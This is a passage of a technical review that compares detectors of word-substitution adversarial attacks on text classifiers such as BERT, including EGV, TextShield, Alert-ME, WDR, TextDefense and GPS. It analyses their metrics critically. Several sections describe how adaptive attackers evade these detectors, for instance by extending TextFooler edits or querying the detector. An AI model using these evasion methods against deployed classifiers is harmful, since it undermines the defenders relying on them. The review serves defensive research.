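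The same problem affects the high scores on DeepWordBug, where EGV's F1 ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. On AG News with BERT, its accuracy was 84.8% and its F1 was 0.92. If this is detection accuracy, more than 80% of the texts were adversarial, and flagging every text would have given an F1 of at least 0.90. It is also unclear why synonyms should help much against misspellings, since a thesaurus has no entries for misspelled words such as "herat".

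### What the attributions add

The paper's results table compares EGV only with RS&V and FGWS, not with a version of EGV that ranks words differently. RS&V is the closest to a control because it chooses words at random. EGV had a higher F1 than RS&V in 24 of 27 comparisons but higher accuracy in only 10. A more sensitive detector could produce this pattern without choosing better words.

An experiment to isolate the effect of Integrated Gradients would change only how the words are ranked, keeping the synonyms, the number of replaced words and the number of variants the same. Each ranking would need its own threshold, set to give the same false positive rate on clean texts. Ranking by the length of the plain gradient is an obvious alternative to test, since it found far more of the planted tokens on BERT than Integrated Gradients did. Leave-one-out and random choice would also be useful comparisons.

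One related experiment suggests that it could be hard to improve on choosing which words to replace at random. In *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks*, El Lel and colleagues (2025) built a voting defence that replaces words with random words from the training data, whether or not they are synonyms. They first made it favour important words, measuring a word's importance by how much the prediction changed when they replaced it with "the". F1 improved steadily as they weakened this preference, and it was highest when every word was equally likely to be replaced.

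This is evidence against the assumption that a defence should concentrate on important words, but it is not conclusive for EGV, because El Lel and colleagues did not use Integrated Gradients and their replacements need not preserve meaning. Replacing the important words of a clean review with words that mean something else can destroy the evidence for its label. Synonyms do less damage, so using them might make it safer to target important words.

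The defence averaged an F1 of 83% on IMDB and Yelp, compared with 77% for RS&V and 74% for FGWS. If unrelated words work at least as well as synonyms, the vote probably works less because it finds the attacker's edits than because the adversarial label is fragile. Almost any change to the text may flip that label, while a long clean review has enough other evidence to keep its label.

Attributions might still be useful when combined with other clues. *Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses Integrated Gradients together with attention and word frequency to find edited words. In the invented review, word frequency could reveal "inelegant", which the attributions miss. Attributions could also help find a common word that FGWS would leave alone.

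### Substitution rate, votes and cost

Attributions could also let a detector replace fewer words. Moraliyage and colleagues report that EGV has a lower word substitution rate, the share of words that a detector replaces, than its rivals. A low rate keeps the variants closer to the original text and should cause fewer false alarms. The accuracy figures show no clear benefit of this kind, but it is hard to tell because their meaning is uncertain.

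Using more variants makes the result more stable but takes more computation. In experiments by El Lel and colleagues, fewer than five variants did not counter the attacks, nine worked best, and fifteen brought little further gain. Their best setting usually replaced about a third of the words, not counting common function words. A detector that uses synonyms may need different settings.

With nine variants, and 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, one text would need the following numbers of passes through the classifier:

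| Detector | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 2 | 0 | Probabilities and word counts |
| RS&V | 10 | 0 | Logits |
| EGV | 60 | 50 | Gradients |
| EGV with the plain gradient | 10 | 1 | Gradients |

EGV would take about 11 to 16 times as much computation as RS&V, depending on how much a backward pass requires, and nearly all of it would go to the attributions. EGV also needs gradients, which a company protecting its own classifier can compute. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues show in *VoteTRANS* that a voting detector can work with much less access to the classifier. Their method compares only the predicted labels of a text and its transformed versions, and needs neither probabilities nor training.

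## Detecting adversarial text with a classifier trained on attribution scores

A voting detector uses attributions only to choose which words to replace. A defender can instead train a second classifier on the attribution scores of clean and adversarial texts. This classifier learns from the examples how an attack changes the scores, so the defender doesn't need to know this in advance. But it may also learn differences that have little to do with the edited words.

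TextShield and Alert-ME both detect adversarial text with a classifier trained on attribution scores. *Can Interpretability of Deep Learning Models Detect Textual Adversarial Distribution?* (Alhazmi, Aljubairy and colleagues, 2025) also studies attributions as a signal for detecting adversarial text.

### How TextShield detects an attack

Shen and colleagues base TextShield on their argument that an attack which shifts every embedding moves the words with the largest gradients furthest. Attacks that swap whole words may not follow this rule, but a trained detector can still work if those attacks change the attribution scores in some consistent way.

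TextShield's detector has five steps:

1. Classify the text and note the predicted label.
2. Score every token for that label with the plain gradient, guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive gradients), layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients.
3. Drop the signs, so that a score shows how strongly a token matters but not in which direction.
4. Feed each of the four score sequences to its own LSTM.
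5. Combine the outputs of the four LSTMs in a small network that labels the text as adversarial or clean.

The LSTMs receive the attribution scores in order, but not the words. Every sequence has 128 tokens, so short texts are padded and long ones are truncated at the end. A typical IMDB review has more than 200 words, so the detector receives scores for little more than the first half.

For training, Shen and colleagues collected 2,000 adversarial texts per class that had fooled the victim classifier and added the same number of clean texts. They generated the adversarial texts with PWWS, TextFooler, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and an improved version of that genetic attack. Larger training sets barely improved the defence. To test the detector on one attack, they trained it on the other three. This is a useful precaution, but all four attacks substitute synonyms and two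 are closely related, so the detector was never tested on a very unfamiliar attack.

### An integral over one word at a time

TextShield's formula for Integrated Gradients differs from the standard one. Write $F_j(X, v)$ for the classifier's probability for the predicted label $j$ when the vector $v$ takes the place of word $i$'s embedding and the rest of the text $X$ stays the same. With a zero vector as the baseline $e'_i$, the scores for the numbers in the embedding are

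$$(e_i - e'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_j\big(X,\; e'_i + \alpha(e_i - e'_i)\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

The standard path moves all the words away from the baseline together, while here only word $i$ moves. The scores for that word therefore add up to

$$F_j(X) - F_j(X, 0)$$

Completeness holds for each word separately but not for the text as a whole. As in Enguehard's sequential method, each word's total attribution is a leave-one-out score, here obtained by replacing the word with a zero vector. One extra forward pass per word would give this score exactly.

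The detector's reported running time seems too short for its attribution formula. With 50 steps for each of 128 tokens, the formula requires 6,400 gradient computations. Shen and colleagues report about 60 milliseconds for the whole detector, on a graphics card that needs 20 to 30 milliseconds to run BERT once. That leaves time for only two or three runs, which is too few even for the standard path with 20 steps. The software probably used a very coarse approximation or a different calculation, so TextShield's results are weak evidence about accurately computed Integrated Gradients.

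### Detection results

The table gives F1 scores in per cent for detecting attacks on BERT. The second number in each cell is the score for WDR, a rival detector that uses a classifier trained on how the logits change when words change.

| Attack | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 92.2 / 90.1 | 92.7 / 89.2 | 91.8 / 89.2 |
| Genetic | 92.9 / 88.4 | 91.8 / 88.0 | 91.2 / 87.2 |
| Improved genetic | 89.9 / 85.7 | 92.0 / 87.5 | 91.0 / 87.1 |
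| TextFooler | 95.1 / 94.0 | 96.6 / 95.0 | 97.5 / 95.9 |

TextShield outperforms the rival detectors in all 12 settings, by 3.1 points on average. However, Shen and colleagues copied the rival detectors' figures from earlier papers, so the detectors were not tested on the same adversarial texts. At least one copied figure may also be wrong, because the F1 and recall listed for FGWS against TextFooler are identical on AG News and IMDB. Given these problems, a three-point lead is too small to show which detector is better.

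The scores themselves are high. If half of the test texts were clean, as in the paper's defence experiments, we can also work out the false positive rate from F1 and recall $R$:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{2R}{F_1} - R - 1$$

This gives between 3% and 11%, depending on the dataset and attack.

Other kinds of attack were harder to detect. Against Visual, an attack that edits characters, F1 was about 85%. Against two attacks that rewrite sentences, F1 ranged from 76.9% to 81.4%, and the same formula gives false positive rates of 17 to 23%. Clean texts don't depend on the attack, so the higher rates suggest that Shen and colleagues used differently trained detectors in these tests. WDR and FGWS also did worse on these attacks, and TextShield still outperformed both.

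The full defence, which also tries to correct the texts it flags, did poorly against BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model. On AG News with BERT, the defended classifier correctly labelled only 63.0% of the texts edited by BERT-Attack, even though the detector was trained on examples from that attack. It correctly labelled 89.5% of those edited by TextFooler.

### What each attribution method contributes

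Shen and colleagues removed one of the four LSTMs at a time to see how much each attribution method matters. For a CNN on AG News, they measured the accuracy of the full defence on adversarial texts, not the detector's F1. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Removed | TextFooler | PWWS | Genetic | Improved genetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.9 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
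| Guided backpropagation | 7.4 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.8 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 6.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| All four | 34.8 | 29.6 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 35.4 |

Removing the plain gradient, which takes the least compute of the four scores, hurt the detector most against all four attacks. Integrated Gradients contributed no more than guided backpropagation, which did badly in Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. A score can apparently help a detector even if it explains the classifier poorly.

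The experiment gives no reason to spend extra computation on path integration, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. The four methods measure similar things, so the other three can partly make up for a missing one. A small drop in accuracy may only mean that the missing score is redundant. Removing an LSTM also makes the detector smaller, which could lower its accuracy regardless of which scores that LSTM received.

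Comparing a detector that uses only the plain gradient with one that uses only Integrated Gradients would answer the question more directly. Both would need the same network size and several training runs, because differences of a tenth of a point between averages are probably noise. The Integrated Gradients scores should also come from the standard path, because according to the formula in the paper, this experiment compared gradients with a form of leave-one-out.

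### Replacing suspect words

Once TextShield flags a text, it tries to restore the original label. It uses the plain gradient scores $R_i$ and treats word $i$ as a suspect if

$$R_i > R_{\min} + \beta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

It then replaces each suspect word with its most frequent synonym and classifies the text again. Suppose four words have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With $\beta = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.42, so the last two words are suspect.

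Shen and colleagues found that $\beta = 0.4$ worked best on AG News. They write that $\beta = 1$ makes every word a suspect, but under the formula it makes none a suspect, because no score exceeds the maximum. Anyone reusing 0.4 would need to check whether the software follows the formula or the explanation.

On IMDB reviews edited by TextFooler, the defence raised BERT's accuracy from 28.0% to 86.5%, but lowered it from 92.3% to 88.3% on clean reviews. On AG News, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 89.5% on edited texts and fell only from 94.6% to 94.0% on clean ones.

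Shen and colleagues tested other ways for the corrector to pick suspect words, while keeping the same rule for replacing them. Picking rare words instead of using attributions lowered accuracy by 7.3 to 10.6 points, and picking nouns and verbs lowered it by 5.8 to 7.0 points. This comparison, which the Explainability-Guided Vote lacks, favours attributions. It supports plain gradients in particular, since they did not try Integrated Gradients or random words in the corrector.

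### Alert-ME and its "integrated gradients"

*Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) presented the first version of Alert-ME. The framework is called EDIT in a revision from October 2025. It detects adversarial texts, tries to repair them, and refers them to a human analyst when the repair fails.

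The detector uses a quantity called "integrated gradients", but the calculation has no baseline and no path. It takes the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to the attention weights $A^{(l,h)}$ between tokens in layer $l$ and attention head $h$. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer.) It averages these gradients over the heads, drops negative values and adds up the layers:

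$$I = \mathbb{1} + \sum_l \left( \operatorname{mean}_h \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(l,h)}} \right)^{+}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix, which gives each token some initial weight on itself. All the gradients come from the real input, so one backward pass is enough. Completeness does not hold, and none of the theory of Integrated Gradients applies. The 2025 revision keeps this calculation and the name. Alert-ME's results are therefore evidence about attention gradients.

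A second set of scores multiplies each attention weight by its gradient before averaging. Alert-ME then describes a text by the statistics of four distributions:

- the attention scores weighted by gradients
- the attention gradients alone
- how often the text's words occur in the training data
- how often words with unusually high attention scores occur

For each distribution, the method computes statistics such as the mean, variance, skewness and entropy. This turns a text of any length into a short list of numbers, but loses the order of the words. Sabir and colleagues trained five ordinary classifiers on these lists and chose LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

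### Current results for Alert-ME

In the 2025 revision, the detector has an average F1 of 89.7% across four datasets and two victim classifiers. Its F1 and recall seem to be averages over clean and adversarial texts, while WDR's cover only adversarial texts. The table therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of recall on adversarial texts and the share of clean texts classified as clean. All figures are percentages.

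| Dataset and classifier | Alert-ME | WDR | Clean texts Alert-ME flagged | Adversarial texts Alert-ME missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 88.3 | 87.8 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 85.8 | 83.5 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| IMDB, BERT | 90.8 | 87.8 | 13.0 | 5.5 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 87.5 | 90.0 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| SST-2, BERT | 89.0 | 82.3 | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 88.5 | 81.5 | 13.5 | 9.6 |
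| Yelp, BERT | 93.3 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 94.6 | 90.9 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

Alert-ME averages 89.7% and WDR 87.0%. Most of the difference comes from the short texts of SST-2. Alert-ME also computes its features faster, taking 0.05 to 0.15 seconds per text, compared with 4 to 8 seconds for WDR.

The false positive rate averages 13%, but it varies between experiments. In a separate test on 500 clean AG News texts with BERT, Alert-ME flagged 4.0%, compared with 14.0% in the main results. On IMDB, it flagged 10.2% of clean reviews in the separate test and caught 82.4% of reviews edited by TextFooler, a lower recall than the main results suggest.

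The detector generalized well to some attacks it had not seen in training. Its median accuracy was 95.5% on TextFooler, but 86.5% on a stricter version that makes subtler changes. BAE was the hardest attack, at 83.5%, although the training data included it. WDR did slightly better on BAE, at 85.0%. When Sabir and colleagues varied the number of attacks in the training data, performance levelled off after about four.

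Alert-ME's developers did not compare it with TextShield's detector because they could not find TextShield's code. The published figures for the two are hard to compare because the attacks and training data differ. The developers of a later detector that masks words re-implemented TextShield.

### Edited words or an uncertain classifier

Sabir and colleagues argue that an attack shifts the classifier's focus to irrelevant words. They write $\phi(x)$ for the scores of the original text and $\phi(x')$ for those of the edited text, and expect a large distance between the two. But a detector receives only the edited text, so it cannot measure this distance and must instead rely on some unusual property of $\phi(x')$ alone.

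The overall size of the scores could help a detector recognize adversarial text. With two categories, the gradient of the probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1 - p)$, which is largest when the classifier is unsure. In the example from Mozes and colleagues, the classifier was 56.3% confident in its label for the edited film review and 99.9% confident after the detector had restored the words. The factor is 0.246 for the edited review and 0.001 for the restored one. If the logits respond equally strongly to the words in both versions, the gradients are about 250 times as large for the edited review.

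TextShield uses gradients of the probability, so its LSTMs could learn to flag texts with large scores throughout, without comparing one word with another. Rescaling the scores of every text to the same total, or training a detector on the classifier's confidence alone, could test this, but Shen and colleagues report neither. We therefore don't know how much information the attributions add beyond the classifier's confidence.

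In Alert-ME, the spread of the attention gradients separates clean from adversarial texts well by itself. Sabir and colleagues report the effect size, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical variation within the groups. For BERT on IMDB, the effect size between clean and adversarial test reviews is 3.3. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold on the spread alone would classify about 95% of the texts correctly. The complete detector managed 90.8%, so the curves can't be that regular, but on long reviews this one statistic may still provide most of the useful information. For BERT on SST-2, the effect size is 1.5, which would correspond to only 77% under the same assumption, so the other features must matter more there.

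Another experiment suggests that the detector reacts mainly to successful attacks. Sabir and colleagues edited AG News texts with BAE to fool BERT, then passed them to RoBERTa with a detector trained for RoBERTa. Of the edited texts, 42% also fooled RoBERTa, the detector flagged 49%, and 6% both fooled RoBERTa and escaped detection. If all three figures refer to the same texts, the detector caught about 86% of the texts that fooled RoBERTa but only about 22% of those that did not. For texts edited to fool RoBERTa and then passed to BERT, the same calculation gives about 89% and 58%.

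This is acceptable for a defender who only wants to stop wrong predictions, but a defender who wants to notice attempted attacks would miss many of them, even though the texts contain the same kind of edits.

Finding the words an attacker changed is much harder than flagging the text, and high attributions are a weak guide to them. In tests by Sabir and colleagues, TextShield's method of selecting words had a balanced accuracy of 65%, averaged over four datasets and two classifiers. Guessing would give 50%. Word frequency alone reached 66%, and Alert-ME's combination of several clues reached 71%.

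This fits the success of TextShield's corrector, which doesn't have to find the words the attacker changed. Replacing any words that strongly support the wrong label may be enough to correct the label. In the review with "inelegant", for instance, replacing "pleasant", which the attacker didn't change, with a weaker word could restore the negative label.

### An attacker who knows about the scores

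Sabir and colleagues also tested attackers who try to keep the scores looking normal. They changed TextFooler, PWWS and BAE to accept a replacement only if

$$0.6\,\big(1 - \cos(a, a')\big) + 0.4\,\big(1 - \cos(g, g')\big) < \tau$$

Here $a$ and $g$ are the attention and gradient scores of the original text, and $a'$ and $g'$ are those of the edited text. The limit $\tau$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The cosine is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

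For the restricted attacks, the share of texts that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection was often below 14%. For ordinary TextFooler, it reached 36% on AG News with RoBERTa. Attackers who know about the detector should do at least as well as those who don't, so the restrictions probably reduced the attack's ability to fool the classifier more than they helped it evade detection.

The cosine is also a poor match for the features Alert-ME uses. Doubling every score in a text leaves the cosine at 1 but doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, which are two of those features. An attacker with access to the trained detector could instead run it on each candidate text and keep the edits that make the text look clean, which would be a much harder test than the one Alert-ME has passed.

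## Detecting adversarial text by masking words

A defender can also mask or delete the words of an incoming text one at a time and measure how the victim classifier's output changes. Like the voting detectors, this approach assumes that an adversarial label is fragile, so masking or deleting one word may restore the original label. Most of these detectors need no gradients, and none needs a path through embedding space.

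### Word-level differential reaction

Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, introduced word-level differential reaction (WDR), the rival method that appears in the tests of TextShield and Alert-ME. It replaces word $i$ with the unknown token and records how far the original label is still ahead:

$$\mathrm{WDR}_i = z_y(x_{\setminus i}) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x_{\setminus i})$$

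Here $y$ is the label of the full text, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $z_k$ is the logit of category $k$. A negative score means that removing word $i$ changes the label.

In one example, an attacker replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly" in a negative film review, which made the classifier call it positive:

| Removed from the original | Score | Removed from the edited text | Score |
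|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.89 | Nothing | 4.02 |
| "worst" | 3.43 | "tough" | −3.64 |
| "sick" | 6.76 | "silly" | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | "absolutely" | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | "realized" | 2.43 |

The score is the margin that remains after a word is removed, not the change in the margin, which for "tough" would be 7.66. The scores therefore also reflect the classifier's confidence in the full text. Even "absolutely", which the attacker did not change, scores 6.86 in one version and 0.79 in the other. A detector could learn from the two edited words or from the lower margins across all words. Mosca and colleagues did not test a detector that uses only the margin of the full text.

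Their detector sorts the scores, which discards the word order, and passes the list to XGBoost, a decision-tree classifier similar to LightGBM. They trained it on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of them edited by PWWS to fool DistilBERT, and tested it in other settings without retraining. They also ran FGWS, the detector that replaces rare words, on the same texts. All figures are percentages, and the victim model is DistilBERT unless the table lists another.

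| Test setting | WDR, F1 | WDR, recall | FGWS, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 92.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3 | 86.0 |
| IMDB, BAE | 88.0 | 96.3 | 65.6 |
| AG News, PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1 | 89.5 |
| IMDB, PWWS, LSTM | 84.1 | 86.8 | 80.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1 | 78.9 |

Across two training sets and 28 test settings, WDR did worse than FGWS only five times. Its performance did not drop in the move from film reviews to news topics, which is impressive because the task and the number of categories both changed.

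The detector was weaker on short texts. Its F1 and recall on Rotten Tomatoes imply that it flagged more than a third of the clean reviews, probably because a one-sentence review may depend on a single word even if nobody has edited it. On IMDB, it flagged 10.5% of clean reviews and caught 95.2% of edited ones at its default threshold. A more sensitive threshold raised these figures to 17.7% and 98.4%.

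### A detector trained on SHAP values

In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) trained their detector on SHAP values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of other words. They cut each text to 100 tokens, computed a SHAP value for every token and category, and fed these values to a random forest, a support vector machine or a small neural network.

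They used DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing differences from reference texts backwards through the network. Shapley values are defined in terms of removing words, but DeepSHAP does not actually remove any. It also needs access to the network's internals.

The best of the three classifiers detected PWWS attacks on a Bi-LSTM with an F1 of 0.96 on IMDB, 0.94 on Yelp, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST-2. The Yelp collection had only 940 texts, a fifth of which were used for testing. On AG News, performance levelled off after 3,000 to 4,000 training texts.

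The detector transferred poorly between datasets. When Huber and colleagues trained it on SST-2 and tested it on IMDB, F1 was 0.42, worse than the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Training on IMDB and testing on SST-2 gave 0.56. Training on Yelp worked better, with 0.71 on IMDB and 0.66 on SST-2. Unlike WDR, this detector keeps the scores in text order, so it may have learned where in a text the important words of one dataset tend to be.

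SHAP values also reflect the classifier's confidence, because they add up to the output minus an average output. This might explain why, on a two-dimensional map of the AG News scores, the clean texts formed four groups, one for each topic, while most adversarial texts formed a single separate group. It might also explain why a linear support vector machine reached an F1 of only 0.67 on this dataset, against 0.90 for a nonlinear one. If the adversarial texts are those with middling confidence, a single straight boundary cannot separate them from confident predictions on both sides.

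### TextDefense and the size of the scores

TextDefense needs no second classifier. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, a different team from TextShield's, delete each word in turn and record the drop $s_i$ in the probability of the predicted label. This is ordinary leave-one-out. They then compute

$$H = -\sum_i |s_i| \log |s_i|$$

and flag the text if $H$ exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold with about 100 adversarial texts and their originals.

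TextDefense calls $H$ an entropy, a measure of how evenly importance is spread over the words. But entropy requires shares that add up to one, and these scores do not add up to one. If a text has ten words that each score 0.001, $H$ is 0.07. If they each score 0.02, $H$ is 0.78, even though the importance is spread just as evenly. TextDefense therefore responds largely to how strongly the classifier reacts to deletions in general.

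That still works well against standard attacks. Shen and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a random adversarial text gets a higher value than a random clean one. For BERT on Amazon reviews, the AUC was 0.98 against TextFooler, compared with 0.83 for FGWS on the same texts. On tweets, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the attack. A threshold that caught 96% of adversarial Amazon reviews also flagged 12% of clean ones.

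The detector hardly depends on choosing the important words. When it deleted only two random words from each Amazon review (88 words on average), its AUC against TextFooler was still 0.94. In most reviews, the attacker had probably changed neither word. The classifier's prediction therefore seems sensitive to deletions throughout the adversarial text, as one would expect if its margin is narrow.

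An attacker can remove this fragility by continuing after the label has changed. Shen and colleagues let TextFooler run until the classifier gave the true label less than a target probability:

| Target probability | Attacks that succeed | Words changed | Grammatically acceptable | AUC of TextDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 93.0% | 13.1% | 41.5% | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 90.9% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 0.86 |
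| 0.05 | 87.0% | 19.5% | 30.0% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 76.2% | 23.3% | 21.8% | 0.66 |

Evading the detector takes more word changes and makes the grammar worse, but three quarters of the attacks still succeed when the detector has lost most of its ability to catch them. Text edited this heavily is often no longer adversarial in the strict sense, because people may understand it differently from the original.

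A separate test limited an attacker who knew about TextDefense to changing 20% of the words. TextFooler's success rate fell from 82.9% to 30.8%, with a threshold that flagged 11% of clean texts.

Shen and colleagues also replaced the deletion scores with the size of each word's gradient. The AUC fell to between 0.12 and 0.26, and they concluded that gradients do not capture a word's real importance. But an AUC far below 0.5 means the values still separate the two groups, but in reverse order. Flagging texts with low values instead would have given an AUC of 0.74 to 0.88.

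The formula may have reversed the order. Deletion scores cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, but gradient sizes can, and $-|s|\log|s|$ is negative when $|s|$ is above 1. If adversarial texts have large gradients, they would get very low values of $H$. The experiment shows that gradients do not suit this formula, but it gives little evidence about whether a detector could use them.

*Con-Detect* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2023) likewise adds up a text's contribution scores and finds that the total is generally higher for adversarial texts. Its detector cut the success rate of attacks from 100% to 0% in the best cases and to around 70% in the worst. These figures are hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every text would also cut the success rate to 0%.

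### How Guided Perturbation Sensitivity works

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), from Tuck and Verma, combines gradients with masking. Gradients decide which words to mask, and the detector then measures the movement of a vector inside the victim classifier instead of the change in its output:

1. Score every word by the length of the plain gradient of the classifier's loss for the predicted label.
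2. Select the 20 words with the highest scores.
3. Average the last layer's vectors over all ordinary tokens, which gives one vector $v(x)$ for the whole text.
4. Mask one selected word, compute the vector again, and repeat for the other words.
5. Give a Bi-LSTM two numbers for each word, its gradient score and its sensitivity, in the order of the text. Words outside the top 20 get zeros.

The sensitivity of word $i$ is the cosine distance between the two vectors:

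$$s_i = 1 - \frac{v(x) \cdot v(x_{\setminus i})}{\lVert v(x) \rVert \, \lVert v(x_{\setminus i}) \rVert}$$

A word's sensitivity is 0 if masking it leaves the direction of the vector unchanged. In an example from the paper, an attacker replaces "awful" with "terrible" in a one-line review. The sensitivity of "terrible" is 0.028, compared with 0.014 for "awful" in the original review and about 0.01 for the neighbouring words.

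If a word consists of several pieces, GPS adds up the lengths of their gradients. Misspelled words often split into more pieces, so this rule probably moves them up the ranking.

### Random words and important words

Tuck and Verma compared four ways of choosing the 20 words. Attention rollout follows the attention weights through the layers, and Grad-SAM multiplies these weights by their gradients. The table shows the mean sensitivity over three datasets, three attacks and two victim classifiers, RoBERTa and the larger, related model DeBERTa.

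| Choice of words | Clean texts | Adversarial texts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| Attention rollout | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

Adversarial texts were about 1.9 times as sensitive even when the masked words were chosen at random. As with TextDefense, this sensitivity extends well beyond the words the attacker changed. About one in nine experiments showed no increase in sensitivity.

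Yet the choice of words to mask affected detection a lot. On IMDB with RoBERTa and BERT-Attack, accuracy was 84.5% with the gradient ranking and 74.1% with random words. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six combinations of dataset and classifier. It includes two rival methods, TextShield and a detector from Zheng and colleagues that measures how sharply the loss can rise near the input.

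| Attack | Random | Attention rollout | Grad-SAM | Plain gradient | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 71.0 | 72.5 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| TextFooler | 78.3 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 85.4 | 84.9 |

The plain gradient was the best of the four rankings in 16 of 18 settings. Some of its lead over random selection may come from giving the Bi-LSTM more information, rather than from choosing better words. Random selection assigns every chosen word an importance of 1, so the Bi-LSTM learns only from the sensitivities. With the gradient ranking, it also receives the size of each gradient.

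As in TextShield, the gradient's size depends on the classifier's confidence. Here the gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label. To separate the two effects, one could rank words by gradient but give the Bi-LSTM only the sensitivities. Tuck and Verma do not report such a test.

GPS beat TextShield in 14 of 18 settings and tied in one. It lost in the other three, all on AG News and each by less than a percentage point. Tuck and Verma tested their own reconstruction of TextShield, so some of the gap may come from differences between it and the original. The largest gaps were on IMDB. If the reconstruction kept TextShield's limit of 128 tokens, it would have missed many edits in these long reviews.

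The sharpness detector did better than GPS in four of the six settings with BERT-Attack, including every Yelp setting. BERT-Attack was the hardest of the three attacks for GPS, whose accuracy dropped to 75.5% on IMDB with DeBERTa.

### Finding the edited words

Ranking words by importance can help only if the edited words rank near the top. For Yelp reviews with up to six edits, the 20 words with the largest gradients included more than 80% of the edited words. An average Yelp review has 152 words, so 20 words chosen at random would include about 13% of them. The replacement words in these attacks usually mattered to the new label, although an attack doesn't require this.

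Tuck and Verma then asked whether rankings that place edited words higher also detect more attacks. They measured the quality of each ranking with NDCG, a score that gives more credit for edited words nearer the top, and computed its rank correlation with detection accuracy:

| Group of 24 results | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AG News | 0.90 |
| Yelp | 0.72 |
| IMDB | 0.26, not significant |
| BERT-Attack | 0.66 |
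| TextFooler | 0.52 |
| DeepWordBug | −0.10, not significant |

Finding the edited words is associated with better detection for the two attacks that substitute words, but not for DeepWordBug, which misspells them. On IMDB, random masking already detected 93 to 94% of DeepWordBug cases correctly, which left little room for a better word ranking to improve detection.

The correlations do not prove that finding the edits causes the better detection. Each group contains only four kinds of ranking, and the one that finds the most edits is also the one that passes gradient sizes to the Bi-LSTM.

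### Moving to other datasets, attacks and classifiers

The transfer tests used the gradient ranking. The table compares the F1 of a transferred GPS detector with that of one trained on the test setting. The last column gives TextShield's F1 after the same transfer.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPS, transferred | GPS, trained on the test setting | TextShield, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.806 |
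| IMDB | Yelp | 0.855 | 0.883 | 0.848 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.855 |
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.915 | 0.943 | 0.799 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.862 | 0.943 | 0.815 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.816 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.649 | 0.844 | 0.729 |
| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.827 | 0.852 | 0.822 |
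| DeBERTa | RoBERTa | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.798 |

GPS lost three points or less in eight of the ten transfers. A detector trained on TextFooler did almost as well on BERT-Attack as one trained on BERT-Attack. Moving from BERT-Attack to DeepWordBug lowered the score by about 8 points. The drop was much larger in the other direction, where the detector trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings had an F1 of 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. About 10 points of this drop occur because BERT-Attack is harder to detect in any case, and the other 20 or so come from training on the wrong attack.

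Tuck and Verma attribute the fall to training on a weaker attack. But the same detector reached 0.875 on TextFooler, so training on misspellings helps it detect some word substitutions. A defender could avoid the problem by including at least one word-level attack in the training data.

Both transfers between datasets are within sentiment classification. WDR was tested on a harder transfer, from film reviews to news topics, for which GPS has no published result.

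### Integrated Gradients in the same detector

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Assessing Representation Stability for Transformer Models*, an extended version of the same paper, also ranked the words by Integrated Gradients. They did so for one setting, RoBERTa on AG News with TextFooler:

| Choice of words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% |
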